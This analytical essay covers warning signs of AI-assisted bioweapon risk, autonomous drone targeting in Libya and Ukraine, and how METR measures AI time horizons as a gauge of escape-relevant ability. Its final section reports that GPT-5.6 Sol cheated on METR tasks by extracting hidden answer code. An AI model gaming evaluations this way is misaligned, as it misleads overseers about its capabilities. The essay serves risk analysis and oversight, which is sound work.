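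Some people have already shown intent to carry out biological attacks. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a think-tank study, describes attempts by lone individuals, terrorists and apocalyptic groups, which had limited success. It also quotes Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, who said in September 2023 that classified files contained "fairly recent close-ish calls". Outsiders cannot check that remark, but it suggests that serious attempts do occur.

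Knowledge and hands-on skill tend to go together, which limits how much AI can add. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people want to start an epidemic, ten of them have the knowledge, and ten have the skill. If the two were unrelated, about one person would have both, and a model that gave everyone the knowledge would raise that number to ten. But the same university training usually provides both. If eight people already have both, the model adds only two more. On this reasoning, AI is most useful to someone with partial training who is missing one piece, and much less useful to a complete beginner or an expert.

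Analysts can also monitor the technology itself. CNAS recommended tracking how well AI models give experimental instructions, how far automated and for-hire "cloud" laboratories reduce the need for expertise, research on why some people's genes make them more susceptible to disease, and precision engineering of viruses. These indicators are suited to strategic warning because they change slowly and cannot be used to identify a suspect. There has since been progress in at least one of these areas. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that AI had helped compose complete working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses do not infect people, so this is a sign of progress in design rather than of a weapon.

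### DNA orders as a source of warning

Orders for synthetic DNA can give warning before anything dangerous is made. American firms used to check these orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the US government announced that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*.

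The biosecurity experts quoted there welcomed the policy but named several gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it covers only people who receive federal funding. He also worried that a firm that sees only its own orders may miss purchases that look dangerous only in combination. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said the policy does not apply outside the United States or to benchtop machines already in use. Congress could extend screening to other American buyers, and NTI argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the text of such a law already exists. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects some foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to American customers, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

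Screening also has to keep up with design software. Older methods look for sequences that resemble a listed pathogen or toxin. From 13 October 2026, the federal standard also covers sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that the government had still not issued the promised guidance. Without clear guidance, a firm may flag far too many orders or far too few.

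False alarms matter here because almost every customer is harmless. Suppose, again with invented figures, that firms receive a million orders a year and one is hostile. Screening catches hostile orders 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces about 10,000 alarms, each with about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being real. If checks on the customer's identity and employer then clear 99% of the harmless orders and never clear the hostile one, about 100 alarms remain, each with just under a 1% chance of being real. A chance that size justifies telephoning the buyer's laboratory, but not a police raid.

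A refused order stops one purchase, but it becomes a warning only if the supplier reports it to someone who can compare it with refusals elsewhere, or with a threat the police already know about. Even very good screening coverage would leave an attacker some choice of supplier. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that published information should not let a bad actor easily work out which suppliers might let an order through. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for outside analysts to judge how much reassurance to take from a lack of alarms.

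Customs officers sometimes find material that the firms miss, mostly by chance. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Officials have also discovered unlicensed laboratories inside the country by accident.

### What AI companies can see

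AI companies have evidence that did not exist a few years ago, because people tell chatbots what they are trying to do. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company said it had blocked them. The research was dual-use, so the cases do not prove that there was a weapons programme, but they do suggest that analysts should worry about trained people as well as beginners.

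No law required Anthropic to block these users, and the physician Gounder (2026) stresses in *Anthropic report* that it acted voluntarily. Another company with the same evidence might do nothing, or might close the account without telling anyone, and the user could then move to a different model. Some models can also run on a private computer, where no company sees the questions.

Company monitoring can also have gaps that outsiders do not know about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with the company's contractors. Most of those conversations were probably ordinary work, but the filters could not have caught any request for help with such a weapon.

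### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without their safety filters.

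Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and a stock list that included items they did not need. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. These tasks were a proxy for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group tended to do slightly better on individual tasks. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the organisers tracked.

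Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a reduction in success, no effect and more than a doubling. The same model put the gain for the whole sequence at only 1.32, again with a wide interval, compared with the nearly threefold gain that would result if 1.42 compounded across three separate tasks.

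So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The organisers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the sequence, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, they calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%. The trial would therefore miss a doubling 64% of the time, while if AI made no difference it would find no significant benefit about 95% of the time. That makes a null result about 1.5 times as likely if AI does nothing as if it doubles the odds, so someone who began with even odds between the two should end at about 60% for "nothing". If the alternative were a tripling of the odds, the same person would end at nearly 80%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

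The result is also old. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's last weeks, and developers have released several generations of models since. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. One of the leading written biology tests cost more, so time is a bigger obstacle than money. Unless trials get faster, their results will apply to models that most users have already stopped using.

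Other features of the trial could bias the estimate in either direction. The organisers supplied a laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. But real attackers could also take months longer, study at night and ask friends for help, which the participants could not. The trial excluded people with some training, whom the earlier example suggests AI would help most. They are harder to study because two half-trained biologists may have different gaps in their knowledge.

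### Knowledge tests and Anthropic's thresholds

Results from written tests are more worrying than those from the laboratory. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top-performing virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Yet the novices in the trial had access to o3, among other models. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, often cannot recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

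Developers combine such tests with experts' judgement to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

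Anthropic's confidence had changed over the year. In June it called the CB-2 decision on the previous model "much less clear" than earlier ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it treated another model, Opus 5, as CB-1 but not CB-2.

The definition of CB-2 had also changed. It used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies. The new wording, in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a sceptic could reply that the June 2026 model might well have met the old wording. Both could be right, since a company may learn what it meant by a threshold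 only when a model gets close to it.

A company that announces its model has crossed CB-1 is therefore giving an expert opinion about its own product. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. MCNAIR's outside review of the September decision found that the decision relied heavily on tests people had to run by hand, and that the newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May. The company also has mixed incentives, because a dangerous-sounding model may impress customers and officials, but crossing a threshold means expensive safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects AI companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it if the danger is obvious. If so, the announcement reflects the company's decision about how to act more than its test results.

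Such judgements still have some value as warnings, because Anthropic publishes them when it releases the model rather than a year later, and its testers know more about the model than any outsider. But a cautious company will add safeguards before it has proof that a model is dangerous, so the safeguards are not independent evidence of danger.

Governments can reduce this dependence by testing the models themselves. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that agencies be able to evaluate claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. The lab should get better access to models than most outsiders, but if companies pay for much of its work, it will need clear rules about who decides what it publishes.

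### A forecast with a trigger and a countermeasure

A 2025 study shows how to make a warning specific enough for officials to use. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that probability would change if particular events happened first.

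| Condition | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

A result on a named test is an indicator that anyone can check. The forecast also gives officials safeguards to adopt and estimates their benefit. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would avoid 850 expected deaths each year if an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which models attacks by lone individuals, estimates that the risk would rise by the same amount, from 0.15% to 1.0%, if AI made certain skills more common. But it equates that rise with 12,000 expected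 deaths a year, or about $100 billion. This estimate is higher because it implies an average epidemic of about 1.4 million deaths.

ODNI has no specific term for a probability of 0.3% and calls 1.5% "almost no chance", so an official who read only the words would not learn that the risk had risen fivefold.

Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that o3 already had. The warning came about five years early, and governments had not agreed in advance how they would respond. The American rules on DNA screening followed about nineteen months later and are narrower than the safeguards in the forecast, which included mandatory screening in major economies and closed, well-protected AI models.

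After o3 had passed the test, the institute ran another survey around the Active Site trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the 77 respondents gave a median risk of 0.3% for 2028, not the 1.5% that the earlier forecasts implied. The comparison is loose, because the panel was different and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. But it suggests that the 1.5% partly reflected an assumption that such a strong model would also be useful for hands-on laboratory work. When respondents learned the results of the trial, their median fell to 0.2%.

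A laboratory result might therefore make a better trigger than a written test. Parry and colleagues asked respondents how they would judge the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%, or to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. These estimates are opinions, and they varied widely. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Trials also take time, so an official who waits for the next one may not learn until 2028 what models could do in 2027.

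### Whether hands-on skill is still the main barrier

Tacit skill is skill that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Many specialists consider the need for it the main protection against amateur biological weapons, because a model that can only answer questions cannot supply it. CNAS describes sceptics who add that attackers would also have to store and spread a pathogen, and could fail at many points. These sceptics also point to the lack of major attacks despite decades of warnings.

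The trial gives this view some support. About 94% of participants failed to complete the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because videos can show movements that text can only describe. The virologists surveyed by Parry and colleagues had expected 30% of the internet group to succeed, so they too had underestimated how hard the work is for beginners.

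In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on attackers' lack of tacit skill gives false security. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined individual can sometimes do practical work that specialists would expect him to fail at. But it is a single success, and people who try something similar and give up rarely become case studies. Making explosives is also a different problem from working with living organisms.

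The details of the trial support Brent and McKelvey's argument more than the headline result does. Growing cells was expected to be hard because it takes tacit skill, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, a task for which the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Some failures that looked like poor lab technique were therefore due to wrong information, which a better model could correct.

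The two sides of this disagreement would watch for different warning signs. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, an ordinary software release could raise the risk, and the companies' own testers would be best placed to notice. If the main obstacle is lack of practice, the risk will rise more slowly, as automated laboratories take over work that people now do by hand, and laboratory managers would see the signs first. The evidence from 2025 fits a mixture of the two, and the balance depends on the task. Repeating the trial with current models and partly trained participants would reduce the uncertainty more than another written test would.

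Some precautions are worth taking whichever side is right. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural epidemic.

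## Detecting autonomy in weapons used in Libya and Ukraine

Weapons that choose their own targets are hard to identify because they may differ from ordinary drones only in their software. In 2021 a United Nations panel implied that Turkish drones had attacked people in Libya without an operator in control, but its published evidence did not show this. Claims about autonomous weapons in Ukraine are hard to verify for the same reason, on a much larger scale.

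### From remote control to independent target selection

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them as systems that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator (January 2023 version, quoted by DefenseScoop, 2023). This includes systems whose operator can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the 2012 definition was the same except that it had the word "human" before "operator". The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how sophisticated the technology is. Governments have not agreed on an international definition.

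The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines these weapons in nearly the same way. It adds that such a weapon strikes when something around it matches a general "target profile", so its user cannot know in advance exactly who or what it will hit (ICRC, 2026).

Both definitions depend on what a weapon can do, so a drone with an independent mode would arguably meet them even if its operator always steered it by hand. Analysts therefore have to ask separately whether a weapon can act autonomously and whether it did so in a particular attack.

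The table puts the main kinds of control on one scale.

| Level | Who chooses the target | What happens if the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The operator, who also steers the weapon | The attack usually fails |
| Terminal guidance | The operator marks a target and the weapon steers itself for the last stretch | The weapon can still hit the marked target |
| Supervised target selection | The weapon, while an operator watches and can stop it | The operator can no longer stop it, so the outcome depends on its programming |
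| Independent target selection | The weapon, which attacks whatever fits its target profile | The attack continues |

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 counts the last two levels as autonomous. According to Just Security, academics use "human in the loop" for weapons that need an operator to choose the target, and "human on the loop" for weapons an operator only supervises. Real weapons do not always fit one level, because designers can automate each step of an attack separately. CNAS (2021) lists steps such as identifying targets, ranking them, timing the shot and homing in. Under the 2012 version of the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications was not allowed to attack targets that no authorised person had selected.

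Some highly autonomous weapons are old. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints an analysis by James Vincent of The Verge that describes the Israeli Harpy. Developed in the 1980s, the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours and dive on any air-defence radar it detects. Landmines also attack without human oversight. The newer worry is software that recognises people and vehicles through a camera. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher who studies drone warfare, told Vincent that a child in the street does not emit radar signals, but a camera system might mistake the child for a soldier.

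### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone from the Turkish company STM. It flies up to 10 kilometres from its operator, then dives at a target and explodes. Militaries call such weapons loitering munitions because they can wait over an area before attacking.

In March 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, began an offensive against forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar, who had attacked Tripoli the year before. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo, reported that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" like the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It said these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this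 a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The passage does not establish that a machine chose a human target. The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapons hit the convoys. The panel described how the drones were programmed but not how they behaved in any particular attack, and it gave no date, place or victim for an autonomous strike. A drone with terminal guidance can also finish its attack without a data link once an operator has marked the target. The word "find" suggests that the drones searched for targets themselves, but the panel did not explain the term.

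The panel also did not show how it knew about the programming. Aviation Week's *UN* reported that the claim came from a single confidential source. In the panel's report, however, the sentence on programming has no footnote. The footnote citing that source follows the next sentence, about the jamming of Haftar's drones. According to its list of embargo violations, the panel identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. The drones could have arrived earlier, but the list does not help to place them in a particular attack.

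The panel did not report that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. It applied the phrase "significant casualties" to the Pantsir air-defence systems of Haftar's forces, but Vincent applied it to the forces as a whole. Rocket launchers and howitzers were also firing in the offensive, so Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, thought it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. He accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but doubted that anyone knew whether it had been. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to pick targets.

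In *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, considered it impossible to say whether the drones were autonomous weapons. If they only locked onto targets and followed them by camera, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. UNIDIR guessed that they could pick out moving objects, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not set priorities or change tactics. The panel's words support the claim that the drones could complete an attack without a radio link, but are much weaker evidence that the drones chose whom to attack.

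### The headlines and the maker's denial

Many journalists were less careful than the panel. In late May 2021, Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had "attacked soldiers", and only then added "if confirmed". Live Science's headline, *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, added possible deaths. Business Insider described a "rogue" drone that had attacked without being told to, confusing autonomy with loss of control. Even on the most alarming reading, the drones did what someone had programmed them to do. As with Curveball's reports on Iraq, the claim became firmer without new evidence.

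STM denied the claim. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel until the last moment. According to EurAsian Times' account of the interview, he said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. "Autonomous technologies are advancing so fast, but we are not there yet," he added. A Turkish official, İsmail Demir, also denied it, but TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that Turkey had the technology to field the capability.

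These denials are weak evidence, because a company accused of breaking an arms embargo has a reason to deny the most alarming part of the accusation. STM's advertising is weak evidence too. The company had told customers that the drone used machine learning to respond to targets including people, and it had a reason to exaggerate this if buyers pay more for autonomy.

STM's claims about the Kargu's autonomy remain contradictory. Its current product page, *KARGU*, describes a precision strike as "fully performed by the operator", but also advertises software that lets several drones recognise targets and divide them up. On 20 May 2026, at the Turkish military exercise EFES-2026, one operator launched 20 Kargus with live anti-personnel warheads. STM (2026) reported that the drones detected and classified targets, shared them by radio and attacked together. Güleryüz called this "the fully autonomous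 destruction of targets", five years after saying that the technology was not yet capable of it.

It is still unclear who chose the targets, because STM also describes them as "designated". This could mean that somebody had marked each one, or only that the organisers had set them out on the range.

### Claims about autonomous weapons in Ukraine

In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to discuss rules for autonomous weapons. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports growing concern there about the weapons' use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published before the meeting, includes a statement by Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International referring to growing reports that armies were already testing and deploying such weapons. Neither statement identifies a drone or an attack in Ukraine, so they do not establish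 whether either army there lets machines choose targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones, so each has a reason to want drones that can finish an attack without an operator. Jamming gives them at least as much reason to develop terminal guidance, which steers a drone to a target an operator has marked, as independent target selection. A count of autonomous weapons in the war that includes every drone able to home in on a marked target could be many times larger than one based on the definition in Directive 3000.09.

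If Ukrainian technicians recover a Russian drone with a camera and a computer fast enough to recognise vehicles, they know it could have run software that picks targets. But the same parts could also track a target marked by an operator. If the drone's memory has survived, the technicians may be able to read its program, but they would still need to know which mode the operator had switched on. The next batch of drones might also run a newer version.

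Battlefield accounts and official statements can also mislead. A soldier under attack can see a drone turn towards him but not whether somebody is steering it. Either government may describe the enemy's drones as uncontrolled killers and its own as advanced and supervised. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Russia obstructed an international protocol on autonomous weapons and lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept one. Those positions are poor evidence of what either army does, because a country may support a ban out of fear of its enemy's weapons while developing its own in case there is no ban.

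### What each indicator can prove

Kallenborn described autonomy as "a matter of programming" and pointed out that a Kargu-2 used autonomously looks exactly like one used manually. Two drones that look identical can therefore belong at different levels of the scale. A software update can change both levels overnight, so an estimate of a drone's autonomy may be out of date within weeks. Analysts of the Soviet bomb could count tons of uranium and calcium, but software leaves no comparable physical evidence.

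| Indicator | What it can prove | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | That a type of drone was present, and what its parts could support | The same parts serve several levels of autonomy, and the explosion may destroy the memory |
| Behaviour under jamming | That the drone did not need a radio link at the end of its attack | Terminal guidance looks the same, and so does a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable |
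| Training data collection | That somebody is teaching software to recognise certain objects | Surveillance and terminal guidance need similar images |
| Doctrine | What commanders say they allow | Secret orders may differ, and units under pressure may ignore the rules |
| Exercises | That a capability worked in prepared conditions | Organisers set the targets and publicise successes |
| Procurement | How many drones an army has and how fast it is buying them | A later update can add or remove autonomy |

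Behaviour under jamming is probably the most tempting of these to rely on, because observers can see it during a battle, but it cannot show by itself that a drone chose its own target. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 drones attack through heavy jamming. Operators steer 700 of them all the way, 250 have terminal guidance and 50 choose their own targets. Jamming fails to stop 10% of the steered drones, mostly because they trail cables, along with 80% of those with terminal guidance and 90% of the independent ones. Of the 315 drones that press on, 70 are steered, 200 have terminal guidance and 45 chose their own targets. The probability that a drone chose its own target therefore rises from 5% to about 14%, but an analyst who reported all 315 as autonomous would still be wrong six times out of seven.

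STM's product page, exercise report and export figures all come from the company that sells the drone, so they are not independent evidence. Training data could be more independent, but outsiders seldom see it. If they did, a large set of labelled pictures of soldiers would be more worrying than one of tanks, though an army might also use pictures of soldiers to teach drones to avoid its own troops.

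The best evidence of whether a drone acted autonomously would be its own record of its settings and the operator's commands. The army that launched the drone usually holds any such record, but as in Wuhan, those with the most information may also have the most to lose by sharing it. UNIDIR warned that even taking a weapon apart will not always show clearly what it can do.

### Useful warning about a weapon already in service

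STM says the Kargu entered Turkish service in 2018 and that 15 countries use it. A defence minister now has little use for a warning that such drones may one day exist, but could still change what to buy or forbid if warned that they are about to become much more numerous, attack in swarms or attack without human approval.

Scale is the easiest of these to follow. Analysts can watch factories, export contracts and battlefield losses, and a government that sees production rising has time to buy jammers, nets and guns. But the number of airframes is only an upper limit on how many drones could be autonomous. An army might take years to acquire 10,000 suitable drones and then make them all autonomous with a single software update, which could give other governments only days of warning.

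The public had warning of swarming in Turkey because STM wanted customers to know about it. A video in STM (2025) shows six Kargus splitting up to attack a mock vehicle and a mock group of soldiers. The company carried out field tests near Ankara in January 2026 and the live-fire attack with 20 drones that May. Anyone who had followed these announcements could have started to prepare before the live-fire test. A military that develops swarms in secret would not announce its progress, although tests of 20 drones at once are harder to hide than new software on one.

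The removal of human approval is the hardest change to detect and possibly the most important. The ratio of drones to operators can help analysts detect it. If one person spent 30 seconds checking the target of each of 20 drones, the checks would take 10 minutes, a third of the Kargu's endurance. That is possible if the drones wait for one another. But if new targets appear and all 20 drones strike within a minute, the operator cannot have checked each target. He may have approved the whole group, or told the swarm to attack anything in a certain area. Attacks that happen faster than a person could check the targets are therefore a useful indicator, provided the analyst can rule out a list of targets approved in advance.

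Human approval can also become a formality. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) gives the example of Lavender and The Gospel, software that Israel's army reportedly used to help identify targets in Gaza. Neither is an autonomous weapon, since people still decide whether to attack, but operators may come to approve whatever the software recommends. Wreckage and jamming tests would not reveal this, so investigators would have to learn how long operators spent on each decision and how often they refused.

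The UN human rights office warned in 2026 that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people. They seldom publish doctrine or invite foreign officers to exercises, so analysts would depend mainly on evidence from purchases, captured drones and attacks.

### The UN talks and the missing means of checking

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument but left open whether that instrument should be legally binding.

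The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early in the morning of 21 November, after delegates had argued overnight about a few words. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and diplomats said some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections. The conference gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the possibility of a binding instrument is "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and recalled that, a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations.

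Verification has had little place in the debate over autonomous weapons. UNIDIR complained after the Libyan case that verification rarely got much attention, and press accounts of the 2026 decisions mention no inspections or other checks. Campaigners have concentrated on what to prohibit. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to limit the targets, locations and duration of use for the rest. The Biological Weapons Convention also began without inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme while a party to it.

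Some of these limits would be easier to check than others. Investigators can often establish where a drone struck and whether civilians were nearby. A ban on targeting people would be harder to check. Anti-personnel warheads are physical evidence, but STM advertises that soldiers can swap the Kargu's warhead in the field, and drones under full human control carry the same warheads. A requirement for human approval would be hardest to check, since the drone looks the same whether or not a person approved the strike.

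UNIDIR also asked how anyone could certify that such weapons are reliable and legal. Inspectors could examine a weapon's software before an army deploys it, but that would not show what a later update had changed. To check a disputed attack, outsiders would need the army to preserve the records of its operators' commands and let them read those records. Armies have good reason to refuse, because an enemy could use the records to learn how to defeat the drones. Some observers and former officers want states to prepare for negotiations outside the consensus system. Those talks might produce stricter rules sooner, but governments that stayed out would not have to open any records.

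## Measuring how close AI systems are to escaping human control

To escape human control, an AI system would have to work for long stretches without help, get into computers its developers had not given it access to, and keep running after somebody tried to stop it. Testers measure abilities like these in successive models, so analysts have a dated series of results, which they never had for the Soviet bomb. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems, says it wants better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control. Analysts could use such predictors for strategic warning if scores rise steadily enough to project forward and if the abilities measured are the ones a system would need to escape control.

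### How METR derives a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's researchers proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR records how long skilled people take to do each task, runs each model on it about eight times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The original tasks came from software engineering and research and took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

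The curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half) and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks and about 7% of the time on tasks that take a person 167 hours, a working month. Ten independent attempts at such a month-long task would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, because a model often fails a task for the same reason each time.

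The human timings are a weak point because METR averages only the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that counting the failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

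However, the same proportional increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed most of this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the chart probably overstates their progress in those years.

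### Where the measurements stopped working

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that leading models could not do. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, partly because testers had often guessed how long the longest tasks would take a person. Timothy Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

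For the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower limit of "at least 16 hours". METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's calculated time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts (METR, 2026).

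| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

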